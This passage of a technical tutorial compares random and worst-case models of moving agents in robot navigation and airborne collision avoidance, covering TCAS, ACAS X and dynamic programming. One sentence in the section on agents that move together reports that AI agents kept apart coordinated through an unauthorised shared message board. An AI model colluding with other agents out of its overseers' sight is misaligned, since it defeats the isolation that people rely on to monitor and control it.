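
P( F[0,30] far end ) ≥ 0.95.

The statement inside the brackets is true or false for a single run, and the probability covers all the runs that the walkers' random moves can produce. Tumova and colleagues also explain how to score a run by its margin. If the rule is to stay half a metre from people, a run whose closest approach is 0.6 metres scores +0.1, and one that gets as close as 0.2 metres scores −0.3. A tester learns more from these scores than from a count of collisions, because two runs without a collision can differ a lot in how close they came to people.

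### The moves and their probabilities

The corridor's movement set is easy to check because it lists only three moves. An aircraft's movement set takes more thought to define. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, a Lincoln Laboratory report (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011), models the vertical acceleration of the intruder (the aircraft to avoid) as white noise, which means that a new random value is drawn at each step. The steps are one second long, and the values come from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. A bell curve has no end points, so in principle the intruder can accelerate at any rate. The model's only hard limit is a maximum climb or descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute.

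The designer should also record where each number came from. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assume the figure of 3 and say that one could estimate it from radar data. A later engineer who finds only the number in a specification can't tell whether it was assumed or estimated.

The requirement must also define failure. In aviation, failure usually means a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Physical contact is much rarer, so an engineer who counted only that could report a much better figure for the same system.

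### Independent moves cancel

The strongest claim in the complete wording is that each move is independent of the walker's earlier moves. A step to the left can then undo a step to the right, so a walker who never stops moving still doesn't get far.

A single corridor step has a variance of 2/3. Variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation of the walker's position after *n* steps is √(2*n*/3). This is roughly the walker's typical distance from the start. After 30 steps it is 4.5 cells, while a walker who keeps one direction covers 30.

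The table compares three kinds of walker. Across many walkers, each kind moves left a third of the time, moves right a third and stands still a third. The kinds differ only in how much each move depends on the previous one.

| Walker | Spread after 1 step (cells) | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a new move at every step | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Has an 80% chance of repeating the last move, and otherwise draws a new one | 0.8 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
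| Draws one move at the start and keeps it | 0.8 | 8.2 | 24.5 |

Counting single moves would not distinguish these walkers, but they would affect a robot very differently. After 30 steps, about one in a thousand walkers of the first kind is 15 or more cells from the start, while two in three of the third kind are 30 cells away.

Errors in the single-step probabilities matter little by comparison, provided they don't favour one direction. If the walker never stands still and moves left or right with probability 1/2 each, the spread after 30 steps rises from 4.5 cells to 5.5. That is the largest spread these moves can produce when left and right are equally likely and the steps are independent. But people in corridors generally keep walking the way they were going, so a designer who refines the probabilities and still assumes independent steps can be wrong by a factor of five.

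The same thing happens with aircraft, where the random quantity is acceleration. An acceleration in the first of ten seconds changes the speed for all the seconds that follow, so it counts 9.5 times toward the final position, and one in the last second counts only half. With a fresh draw each second, the spread in altitude after ten seconds is

3 × √(9.5² + 8.5² + … + 0.5²) ≈ 55 feet.

An intruder that holds a constant 3 feet per second squared moves 150 feet in the same time. The 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC lies between the two figures. If the intruder draws one acceleration from the bell curve and keeps it, it ends up at least 150 feet off its expected path 32% of the time. Redrawing the acceleration every second reduces this to about 0.6%.

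The requirement should therefore state the interval between draws as well as the size of the acceleration. If a programmer keeps the figure of 3 but runs the simulation in half-second steps, with a fresh draw at each, the spread after ten seconds falls from 55 feet to 39. This unintentionally makes the simulated intruder easier to avoid.

The usual fix is to add the walker's last move to the state, as with its speed earlier. The model still treats the walker as random and without goals, but now includes its tendency to repeat its last move. This triples the number of walker states in the corridor, and the designer must specify how strong the tendency is. A designer who can't settle on one figure can require success for every distribution in a stated collection, called an ambiguity set.

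### Agents that move together

It is just as easy to wrongly assume that agents move independently. Suppose a robot can leave a building by either of two exits, and people block each exit 10% of the time. If the blockages are independent, both exits are blocked 1% of the time. If the same events block both, the figure can be as high as 10%. If the exits are never blocked at the same time, it is zero, as with the sliding door that always covers exactly one of two openings.

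These cases can look the same in separate records for each exit. Suppose a crowd leaves a lecture 5% of the time and blocks both exits. The rest of the time, people block each exit independently, just often enough that each is blocked 10% of the time overall. The robot then finds both exits blocked 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if all blockages were independent. A third exit of the same kind would reduce the chance of being shut in from 1% to 0.1% under independence, but only from 5.3% to 5.0% with the lecture crowd.

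Ordinary events can make many agents move together. Pedestrians stop at a red light, and a change in the weather can make many pilots turn at once. Agents may also communicate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR that AI agents in supposed isolation had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board.

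A designer who has no data on how several agents move at the same time should at least calculate the failure rate under the worst-case dependence between their movements. For two exits, this takes one line of arithmetic. If that rate is acceptable, the designer doesn't need to know whether the agents move independently. Otherwise, the next step is to measure how their movements are related.

### How long, and how many failures

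A probability of failure has little meaning without a period of time. Consider a robot parked in a very long corridor, ten cells from a walker who follows the 1/3 rule. The probability that the walker reaches the robot's cell is 2.6% within 30 steps, 70% within 1,000 steps, and 100% given unlimited time. If a designer writes only "the chance of contact is below 5%", the robot meets the requirement over 30 steps but not over 1,000.

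The unit also affects how many collisions the requirement permits in use. If the limit is one collision in 1,000 crossings, a robot that makes 50 crossings a day could hit someone every 20 days on average, and a hospital with ten such robots could see a collision every other day. Designers usually do better to start with the number of collisions per year that the owner would accept for the whole fleet, then divide by the fleet's yearly crossings to get a limit per crossing.

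### When probability 1 demands the worst case

In a finite model, requiring that "the robot shall never collide, with probability 1" removes the benefit of assuming random movement, although it avoids arguments over what probability of collision to permit.

In the literature on games, *sure* success means that every possible course of events satisfies the requirement. *Almost-sure* success means that the requirement holds with probability 1, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will almost surely finish, but not surely, because an endless run of tails is possible. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) notes that sure success implies almost-sure success and that the converse doesn't hold in general.

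For collisions in a finite model, however, the converse does hold. The argument has three steps:

1. If a collision can happen at all under the robot's policy, it happens after some finite number of moves.
2. Every move in the set has positive probability, so any finite sequence of them has positive probability too. Even 30 steps in one given direction have a probability of about 1 in 206 trillion, which is not zero.
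3. So if the probability of a collision is exactly zero, no sequence of moves leads to one, and an adversary who chooses from the same moves can't cause one either.

Only the list of possible moves matters, not their exact probabilities. *Stochastic Games with Synchronizing Objectives* (2022) states that sure and almost-sure success also coincide for a related kind of "always" requirement.

A designer who insists on zero failures has therefore written a worst-case requirement, even if it is labelled otherwise, and will get worst-case behaviour, such as the detour in the corridor. In the aircraft model, the bell curve allows accelerations of any size, so the intruder has a tiny chance of suddenly moving into the way in almost any close encounter, and safety is practically impossible to guarantee. The designer must either limit the curve to accelerations an aircraft can physically achieve or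 accept some rate of failure.

Once the designer accepts some risk of failure, random and worst-case requirements differ again. An adversary could reach the parked robot in ten steps, but the random walker has a 2.6% chance of reaching it within 30. If the requirement allows a 5% chance over those 30 steps, the robot can stay where it is.

### Waiting for a doorway to clear

The two kinds of requirement also differ when the aim is to reach a goal, even if the designer insists on probability 1. Suppose a walker who follows the corridor rule is standing in a doorway the robot needs to use. At each step the walker stays with probability 1/3 and leaves with probability 2/3, so the doorway clears in 1.5 steps on average. The chance that the walker is still there after five steps is 1 in 243. An adversary with the same three moves could stand still forever, and the robot would never get through.

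In this case, no finite sequence of moves defeats the robot, because however long the doorway has been blocked, it may clear at the next step. Only an agent that stands still in the doorway forever would keep the robot out, and the probability of that is zero.

Researchers in automated planning have names for these situations. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan:

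- A *weak* plan has some chance of reaching the goal.
- A *strong* plan reaches the goal however the uncertain events turn out.
- A *strong cyclic* plan works by trial and error. It may go round a loop many times, but it always has a possibility of finishing, and when it finishes it has reached the goal.

"Drive at the doorway now" is a weak plan because it works only if the walker happens to move. "Wait until the doorway is clear, then go through" is a strong cyclic plan. Taking another route that nobody can block is a strong plan. A designer who assumes random movement can accept waiting, but one who assumes an adversary needs the route that nobody can block, which many buildings don't have.

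A strong cyclic plan succeeds only if the move it needs eventually happens. To guarantee this, the requirement can state either that the walker moves at random with unknown probabilities, or that whenever a situation recurs forever, each possible move in that situation also recurs forever. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, explain that these conditions are interchangeable when the aim is to reach a goal, but not for more complicated aims. They found published algorithms that were meant for the second condition but are correct only for the first.

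Their example has three places in a row, like the left end, middle and right end of a corridor. A walker moves from either end to the middle, and from the middle to either end. If the walker strictly alternates between the ends, every possible move keeps recurring, so the second condition holds. Suppose the robot has a job at the right end that takes five undisturbed steps and must start over after each interruption. The alternating walker is away from the right end for only three steps at a time, so the robot never finishes. If the walker instead picks an end at random on each visit to the middle, it will sooner or later make two trips to the left in a row, which gives the robot its five steps. Here too, the difference is that the random walker's choices are independent of each other, which the condition "each move keeps happening" doesn't require.

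When movement is random, a designer doesn't need accurate probabilities to show that a policy will eventually reach its goal. *Beyond strong-cyclic*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, proves that if a policy with finite memory reaches its goal with probability 1 under one set of probabilities, it does so under every other set that allows the same moves, even if the true probabilities change with the history of the encounter. The robot that waits at the doorway eventually gets through whether the walker leaves with probability 2/3 per step or 1/100, although its average wait rises from 1.5 steps to 100.

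The theorem requires that no possible move has a probability that shrinks toward zero. Suppose the walker is on a phone call and leaves with probability 1/3 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/27 at the third and so on. Leaving remains possible at every step, yet the walker stays forever with probability 56%. A requirement about waiting should therefore include a floor, such as "a walker in the doorway leaves with probability at least 5% at each step, whatever has happened before". The floor also makes it possible to set a deadline, because the average wait is at most 20 steps and the doorway clears within 90 steps at least 99% of the time.

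When no policy can succeed with probability 1, Aminof and colleagues propose a best-effort policy, which keeps some chance of success whenever one remains. It stays best-effort no matter how wrong the probabilities are, as long as the list of possible moves is right. This guarantee is rather weak. In one of their examples, an action that succeeds 70% of the time and another that succeeds 10% of the time both qualify. A designer who cares which one the robot chooses still has to supply probabilities.

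### Mixing the two kinds of requirement

The robot in the corridor has to avoid people and reach the far end, and the designer can set a different standard for each. It is sensible to require that the robot never collides, whatever the walkers do, and that it reaches the far end with probability 1 if they move at random. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* is about problems of this type, in which one strategy must meet one objective surely and another almost surely.

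The definition requires one strategy that meets both parts. Staying in the dock is safe and driving straight ahead is quick, but having both options doesn't give the robot a strategy that is safe and also arrives. At the doorway, the robot can do both if it waits far enough back and enters only when the walker is too far away to return in time. If the doorway is so long that the walker can always get back first, no strategy meets both parts, and the designer has to relax one of them.

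The designer can also divide the disturbances instead of the aims. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that sometimes issues a different command from the one it intended. In the paper's example, the robot issues the intended command 90% of the time and two others 4% and 6% of the time. Its mistakes are random, with known probabilities, while its surroundings may respond in the most harmful way possible. Yu and colleagues look for the strategy with the highest probability of success guaranteed however the surroundings respond.

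This division suits many real systems. An engineer can measure how often a wheel slips by running the robot in an empty hall for a week, and wheel slip isn't a strategic choice. The movements of people in the corridor are much harder to measure. A requirement that treats wheel slip as random and people as adversaries uses probabilities only where there is good data to estimate them.

### Equal probabilities are not the worst case

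Checking for the worst case is more cautious than giving every possibility the same probability, though people commonly suppose that equal probabilities are the most cautious assumption. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos make this mistake in passing when they compare ways to forecast an aircraft's path. They correctly describe worst-case methods as checking whether any possible manoeuvre leads to an NMAC, but a few lines later they call this a special case of the probabilistic method, in which the designer "assigns equal probability to all trajectories". The remark does not affect their own calculations, which use white noise, but a designer who followed it would build a much less cautious system than intended.

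The corridor example shows the error. If the nine two-step sequences are equally likely, the one harmful sequence has a probability of 11%. The detour is justified only if that probability is at least 15%, so the robot crosses. Under the worst-case rule, it takes the detour.

Longer horizons make the gap wider. Giving all 30-step sequences the same probability is equivalent to letting the walker draw each step independently with probability 1/3, so its position still spreads by 4.5 cells. Nearly all sequences move back and forth, and the few that keep going in one direction together get almost no probability. Equal probability for all trajectories is therefore a fairly optimistic assumption about sustained movement.

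A fixed distribution can't imitate an adversary. It would have to put all the probability on the most harmful trajectory, and that trajectory changes with the robot's plan, just as the demon's door followed the robot from one opening to the other.

The remark in the report is correct under one reading. Some collision-avoidance systems raise an alert when the probability of an NMAC exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the system alerts whenever any trajectory leads to an NMAC, as a worst-case method does. But this match results from the zero threshold, and unequal probabilities would give the same alerts as long as none of them was zero.

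## Computing a policy against random movement

Once a requirement gives the possible moves and their probabilities, a computer can find the best policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the final step.

Let *J*ₖ(*s*) be the lowest average cost the system can achieve from state *s* with *k* steps left. With no steps left, this is just the cost of ending in *s*. For every larger *k*,

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ].

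Here *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and the sum runs over every possible next state. The action that gives the minimum is the best one in that state.

The corridor robot that can look again after one step is a short example. With one step left and the walker one cell away, the robot's best action is the detour, so that state has a penalty of 3. States with the walker farther away have no penalty. At the start, the walker's next move has a 1/3 chance of leading to the state with the penalty, so carrying on has an average penalty of 1, as before.

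Working backwards takes far less computation than following every path, because many paths pass through the same states. A walker with three possible moves at each step can take about 206 trillion paths in 30 steps, but it can reach only 61 cells. Finding the chance that it ends in a particular cell takes three multiplications per cell per step, or fewer than 6,000 in total.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

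Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-documented use of this method. The older system in that field, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), relies on a simple forecast instead. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their present velocities, and extends their paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small, TCAS selects an advisory for the crew in two steps:

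1. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to respond, and takes the direction that gives more vertical separation.
2. From the advisories in that direction, it takes the gentlest one that still gives the required separation.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and their crews followed the advisories. However, its straight-line prediction leaves out everything else the aircraft might do. Engineers compensated with many special rules, and it became hard to predict how changing one would affect the rest.

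On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. The second crew followed its advisory, but the first followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew was not complying and reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb. Its rules did not allow that reversal. Other parts of the air traffic system had also failed. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but it might not cover the next crew that does something unexpected.

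### The model behind ACAS X

In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues proposed computing the advisories from a probabilistic model instead of writing rules by hand. With support from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), this work became the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos extended the approach a year later, starting from a version simple enough to follow in full. One intruder without a collision-avoidance system approaches head-on, neither aircraft turns, and the sensors are perfect. Five variables describe the state:

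| Variable | Values on the grid | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 | 21 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Time to closest horizontal approach, τ | 0 to 40 seconds, every second | 41 |
| Current advisory, and seconds until the pilot responds | none, or one of six advisories with a countdown | 23 |

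Multiplying the last column gives about 8.7 million states. The model includes the fifth variable because an advisory takes time to have any effect. The first advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot responds after exactly five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The system can later reverse the advisory or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, and the pilot responds to either change after three seconds with an acceleration of a third of gravity.

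Unless a pilot is carrying out an advisory, each aircraft follows the white-noise model from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The model therefore assumes that the intruder moves very nearly at random. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos replaced the bell curve with five pairs of accelerations to make the sum in the recursion finite. Each pair gives the ownship's acceleration first and the intruder's second. The pair (0, 0) has probability 1/3, and (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) have probability 1/6 each.

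After a second of such movement, the aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. For example, if a level intruder accelerates upward at 3 feet per second squared, after one second it is climbing at 180 feet per minute, which lies between the grid values 0 and 250. The model assigns a probability of 72% to 250 and 28% to 0, so the average is still 180.

Both shortcuts change the amount of randomness. The five pairs reduce the standard deviation of each aircraft's acceleration from 3 to about 1.7, while dividing the probability between grid points adds some spread back. These changes matter less because Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the finished policy with the full bell curve.

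They set these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

An alert therefore has the same cost as a 1% chance of an NMAC. The negative cost is a small reward that favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit they chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

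The recursion took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table of the average cost of each available action in each state. In flight, the system looks up the costs once a second, interpolates between grid points and chooses the action with the lowest cost. The table stores costs instead of actions because interpolation requires averaging, and actions such as "climb" and "descend" can't be averaged.

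### One encounter, second by second

In one simulated encounter, the two aircraft approached head-on while the intruder climbed at about 1,100 feet per minute. Fifteen seconds in, the average costs were 0.012 for advising a descent, 0.013 for giving no advisory and 0.020 for advising a climb, so the system advised a descent.

Alerting accounts for 0.010 of the cost of descending and 0.010 of the cost of climbing. The rest, 0.002 for descending and 0.010 for climbing, comes mostly from the chance of an NMAC and of a later change of advisory. Giving no advisory incurs no alert cost in that second, but its cost of 0.013 includes the chance that the system will have to alert a few seconds later in a worse position. The comparison is therefore between alerting now and waiting one second before choosing again, which is much better than never alerting.

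The pilot began to descend five seconds after the advisory. The intruder then levelled off, which made the descent less effective, and the system strengthened the advisory at 23 seconds. The aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically.

TCAS handled the same encounter badly. At four seconds, the ownship was 324 feet above the intruder and, by straight-line projection, could stay above it by climbing. Ten seconds later, the gap had shrunk to 141 feet, and TCAS reversed its advisory to a descent. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend too. The vertical gap at closest approach was 94 feet, below the 100-foot threshold.

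### When the best action is to say nothing

If the two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, with plenty of time left, the computed policy waits instead of alerting immediately. The table below shows why, using the model's random accelerations for both aircraft and its assumptions about the pilot.

| Time to closest approach | Typical change in relative altitude by then | Chance of passing within 100 feet vertically if nobody receives an advisory | Height the ownship would lose by then if told to descend now |
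|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 620 feet | 13% | 836 feet |
| 30 seconds | 402 feet | 20% | 586 feet |
| 20 seconds | 219 feet | 35% | 336 feet |
| 10 seconds | 77 feet | 80% | 86 feet |

With 40 seconds left, seven out of eight such encounters will resolve without a maneuver. An alert then would probably be unnecessary, and it might send the ownship the wrong way because the intruder is as likely to drift down as up. With 20 seconds left, it is usually clearer which aircraft will be higher, and a descent can still move the ownship 336 feet. With ten seconds left, an ordinary descent alone no longer gives 100 feet of separation. The policy therefore alerts before that point, but not at the first sign of a possible collision. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos say this delay surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

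The system also gives no alerts in the last five seconds. The model's pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would add a penalty of 0.01 without changing the outcome. This rule follows from the fixed delay, not from the intruder's randomness, and would be dangerous if real pilots sometimes responded faster.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer therefore treat the response as random too in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. In one such model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a 1/6 chance of doing so each second, which gives the same average delay of five seconds. A pilot then has a 42% chance of reacting within the first three one-second draws, so a late alert may be worth giving. About 13% of pilots still have not responded after ten seconds, which is also a reason to alert some crews earlier.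 Katz and colleagues describe a random delay of this type as part of the current ACAS X model.

The delay also explains why the policy sometimes advises a climb when the ownship is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, even though the intruder is slightly above it. A pilot told to descend would rise another 125 feet before responding and about 39 feet more before the climb stopped. With little time left, climbing past the intruder is safer than trying to get back below it.

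### A million simulated encounters

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared the policy with TCAS on a million head-on encounters. Each began 40 seconds before closest approach, with both aircraft climbing or descending at up to 1,000 feet per minute. They chose starting altitudes that would bring the aircraft almost exactly together if both flew straight. Random accelerations then separated most pairs, but about 13% would still have passed within 100 feet vertically without a collision-avoidance system.

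| | Computed policy | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 3 | 169 |
| Alerts | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Strengthened advisories | 92,946 | 40,470 |
| Reversed advisories | 9,569 | 197,315 |

The computed policy strengthened advisories more than twice as often as TCAS but reversed them only about a twentieth as often. Reversals matter to crews because they must undo a manoeuvre they have just begun.

The comparison favours the computed policy in two ways. The encounters used the same model of movement from which the computer derived the policy. They also exposed the main weakness of TCAS, because every encounter began on a straight-line collision course and then departed from it at random. TCAS alerted in 99% of them, which was correct given its forecast, although roughly 870,000 of the pairs would have missed each other anyway. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos designed the test to stress the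 logic and warn against treating the results as a measure of performance in real airspace.

A count of three is also too small to give an accurate rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to nine per million, though even nine is far below 169. Despite the coarse grid and the five-point approximation, the recursion produced a policy that worked well against the simulated intruders. The test cannot show whether real intruders move like the simulated ones, although the policy also did better than TCAS when the noise level differed from the model's.

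### The price of an alert

A requirement like the one described earlier limits the rate of collisions, but dynamic programming minimises a sum of costs. The designer connects the two by adjusting the cost assigned to an alert. The system alerts in almost every encounter when this cost is zero, and rarely alerts when it equals the cost of an NMAC. Each value in between gives a policy with its own alert rate and NMAC rate.

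Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plot these pairs of rates as a "safety curve". A designer can use it to find the lowest alert rate that meets a required level of safety, or the safest policy with an acceptable alert rate. Roughly, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than one percentage point when the alert penalty is 0.01, or by more than a tenth of a point when the penalty is 0.001.

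In the million encounters, alerts added about 6,904 to the total cost of the computed policy, while NMACs added 3. Nuisance made up nearly all of the remaining cost because the policy had already prevented almost all the NMACs, not because the designers cared more about nuisance than collisions. The imbalance does show that the costs are settings to adjust and test, not a judgement of what a collision is worth.

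Unnecessary alerts are also a safety risk. Crews who receive many may stop obeying them, and an avoidance manoeuvre can bring the aircraft close to a third one. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that about half the TCAS advisories recorded in the United States over more than four years involved aircraft that were safely keeping 500 feet of vertical separation by sight. Tuning ACAS X for such situations took 15 months of repeated simulation and adjustment, according to Katz and colleagues.

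The tuned system's results are a better guide to its practical value than the head-on test. In simulations based on recorded traffic, the probability of an NMAC with ACAS X was 4.8% of what it would have been with no system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. ACAS X therefore reduced the risk by about 46% relative to TCAS, far less than its 56-to-1 advantage in the head-on test. (The article gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but 54% is roughly the share of TCAS's risk that remained.) ACAS X also issued 56% fewer alerts when aircraft were deliberately 500 feet apart, and 78% fewer when they were deliberately 1,000 feet apart.

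The system did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, issuing 10,363 alerts compared with 7,580. Kochenderfer and colleagues say this happened because their model did not include such approaches. Pilots on parallel approaches fly close together on purpose, and each intends to stay on a known path. A model of random accelerations ignores that intention, so the risk it calculates is probably too high. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest that the system may need more information from the neighbouring aircraft, which would amount to a small forecast of what its pilot will do.

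### Folding horizontal movement into time

Real aircraft turn, so a realistic model also needs the horizontal distance between them, their relative speed and the direction of their relative motion. Adding these three variables to the grid would make the cost table larger than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by separating what the system can influence from what it can't. Its advisories change the ownship's vertical movement, and the model assumes that horizontal movement continues regardless of the advisory. The horizontal variables affect the choice of a climb or descent only by determining how long remains until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

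The calculation therefore has two parts. One works out the cost of every advisory for each possible time τ, as if τ were certain. The other treats horizontal accelerations as random and works out the probability *D*ₖ of having *k* seconds left, for each of about 730,000 horizontal situations. This also uses a backward recursion. The probability of having *k* seconds left in one situation is the average, over the situations that could come next, of the probability of having *k* − 1 seconds left. In flight, the system combines the two parts:

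cost of an advisory = Σ *D*ₖ × (cost of the advisory if *k* seconds are left).

The sum has one more term for the chance that the aircraft do not come close within the 40-second horizon. The two tables together take about 500 megabytes.

This shortcut is slightly optimistic because each cost in the sum is calculated as if, from the next second on, the system will have the exact time left and can choose accordingly. To handle noisy sensors, ACAS X similarly averages the costs over the states the aircraft might be in, as if the uncertainty would disappear one second later. Both approximations work best when the choice of advisory has little effect on how much information the system gains, which is a reasonable assumption here.

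A test on another million encounters, in which both aircraft could turn, suggests how much the probabilities for τ contribute. A simpler version of the policy used a single estimate of τ, the distance divided by the closing speed.

| | NMACs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with probabilities for τ | 2 | 540,113 |
| Policy with a single estimate of τ | 1 | 939,745 |
| TCAS | 101 | 994,640 |

The random model of vertical movement was enough to prevent nearly all the NMACs. But most of the reduction in alerts came from allowing for random horizontal movement, because many aircraft that appear to be on a collision course will pass well to one side.

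### When the intruder has the same system

An intruder that carries ACAS X or TCAS does not move at random, because it maneuvers to avoid the ownship. If both aircraft use the same policy without communicating, their crews can get the same advisory. This would happen, for example, if both aircraft were flying level at exactly the same altitude, because their situations would be identical.

ACAS X prevents this with the coordination messages already used by TCAS. Every aircraft has a unique address, and the one with the lower address chooses its advisory first. It then sends "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend" to the other aircraft, whose system adds a large cost to any advisory that would break the instruction. Otherwise, the receiving system can keep using costs calculated for an intruder that moves randomly.

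A designer could instead compute a joint policy for both aircraft, assuming that each will carry out its part. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared these approaches on 500,000 simulated encounters drawn from a model of recorded traffic. The table gives estimated NMACs per million encounters.

| Policy | Coordination | Perfect sensors | Realistic sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a random intruder | None | 7.0 | 30 |
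| Assumes a random intruder | Messages rule out incompatible advisories | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Joint policy for both aircraft | None | 7.7 | 165 |
| Joint policy for both aircraft | One aircraft chooses for both | not tested | 15 |
| TCAS | Messages rule out incompatible advisories | 12 | 14 |

The joint policy needed fewer alerts, but it was dangerous when the sensors were noisy and the aircraft did not communicate. In one encounter, each system estimated the situation wrongly and advised its crew to descend, on the assumption that the other aircraft would climb. The aircraft passed 15 feet apart vertically and 356 feet apart horizontally.

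The safest combination used the less accurate model, which assumes that the intruder accelerates at random. An intruder that is avoiding the ownship doesn't do this, but the assumption errs on the safe side because it makes the system alert earlier. The messages then cover the most important part of the other aircraft's behaviour, whether it will climb or descend.

The messages still depend on crews following their advisories. A "Do Not Climb" message is useful because the aircraft that sends it is supposed to climb. If its crew descends instead, as at Überlingen, the message makes the other aircraft's system less likely to choose the climb that would separate them, until the sender cancels or changes it. A random model of pilot response helps the sender's system detect that its crew is not complying, but that system must still reverse its own advisory in time.

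Some versions of ACAS X issue horizontal advisories, which are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for example each to its own right, but an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. According to Katz and colleagues, the version for unmanned aircraft chooses the message using a separate table computed from another MDP.

### Several intruders

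Each extra intruder adds at least two variables to the state, its relative altitude and its vertical rate. On the grid above, that multiplies the number of states by 441. ACAS X therefore treats each intruder separately and combines the results.

Following the advice for the nearest intruder can fail badly. In an example from Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, two intruders are at the same horizontal distance, one above the ownship and one below, with 400 feet between them. The one above is slightly closer, so a system that considers only the nearest intruder advises a descent toward the other.

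ACAS X instead looks up the cost of every action against each intruder, takes the highest of those costs for each action, and chooses the action for which it is lowest. Katz and colleagues describe this as a max-min rule because they work with benefits instead of costs. Suppose the costs were as follows:

| Action | Against the intruder above | Against the intruder below | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
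| Climb | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Descend | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No advisory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The system gives no advisory for the moment. The rule is cautious about which intruder matters most, but it does not assume worst-case movement, since each cost is still an average over random accelerations.

The rule can also underestimate the total danger. If each of two intruders has an independent 5% chance of causing an NMAC, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, but the rule counts only 5%. Adding the costs would correct this, but would also count the same alert twice. Encounters with several intruders are rare, so a rough rule is easier to accept.

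### ACAS X in 2026

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, is the furthest along. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the first technical standard for ACAS Xa dates from September 2018, and the International Civil Aviation Organization added the system to the international rules in November 2022. The FAA has also approved it, along with ACAS Xo, an extension for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. In Europe, EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed allowing ACAS Xa in the airspace of the single European sky. TCAS remains in wide use, and the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) covers both systems.

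ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also has a published standard. *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (sUAS News, 2021) explains that it includes horizontal manoeuvres because these aircraft are smaller and slower. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that new FAA equipment standards took effect on 26 February 2026, and quotes an industry executive as saying they include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu.

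ACAS Xr is intended for helicopters and other rotorcraft. The avionics company Sagetech has flown a prototype with airborne and ground-based radar, as described in its *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report*. Katz and colleagues see a need for ACAS Xr because TCAS worked as intended but did not prevent the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025.

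## Computing a policy against the worst movement

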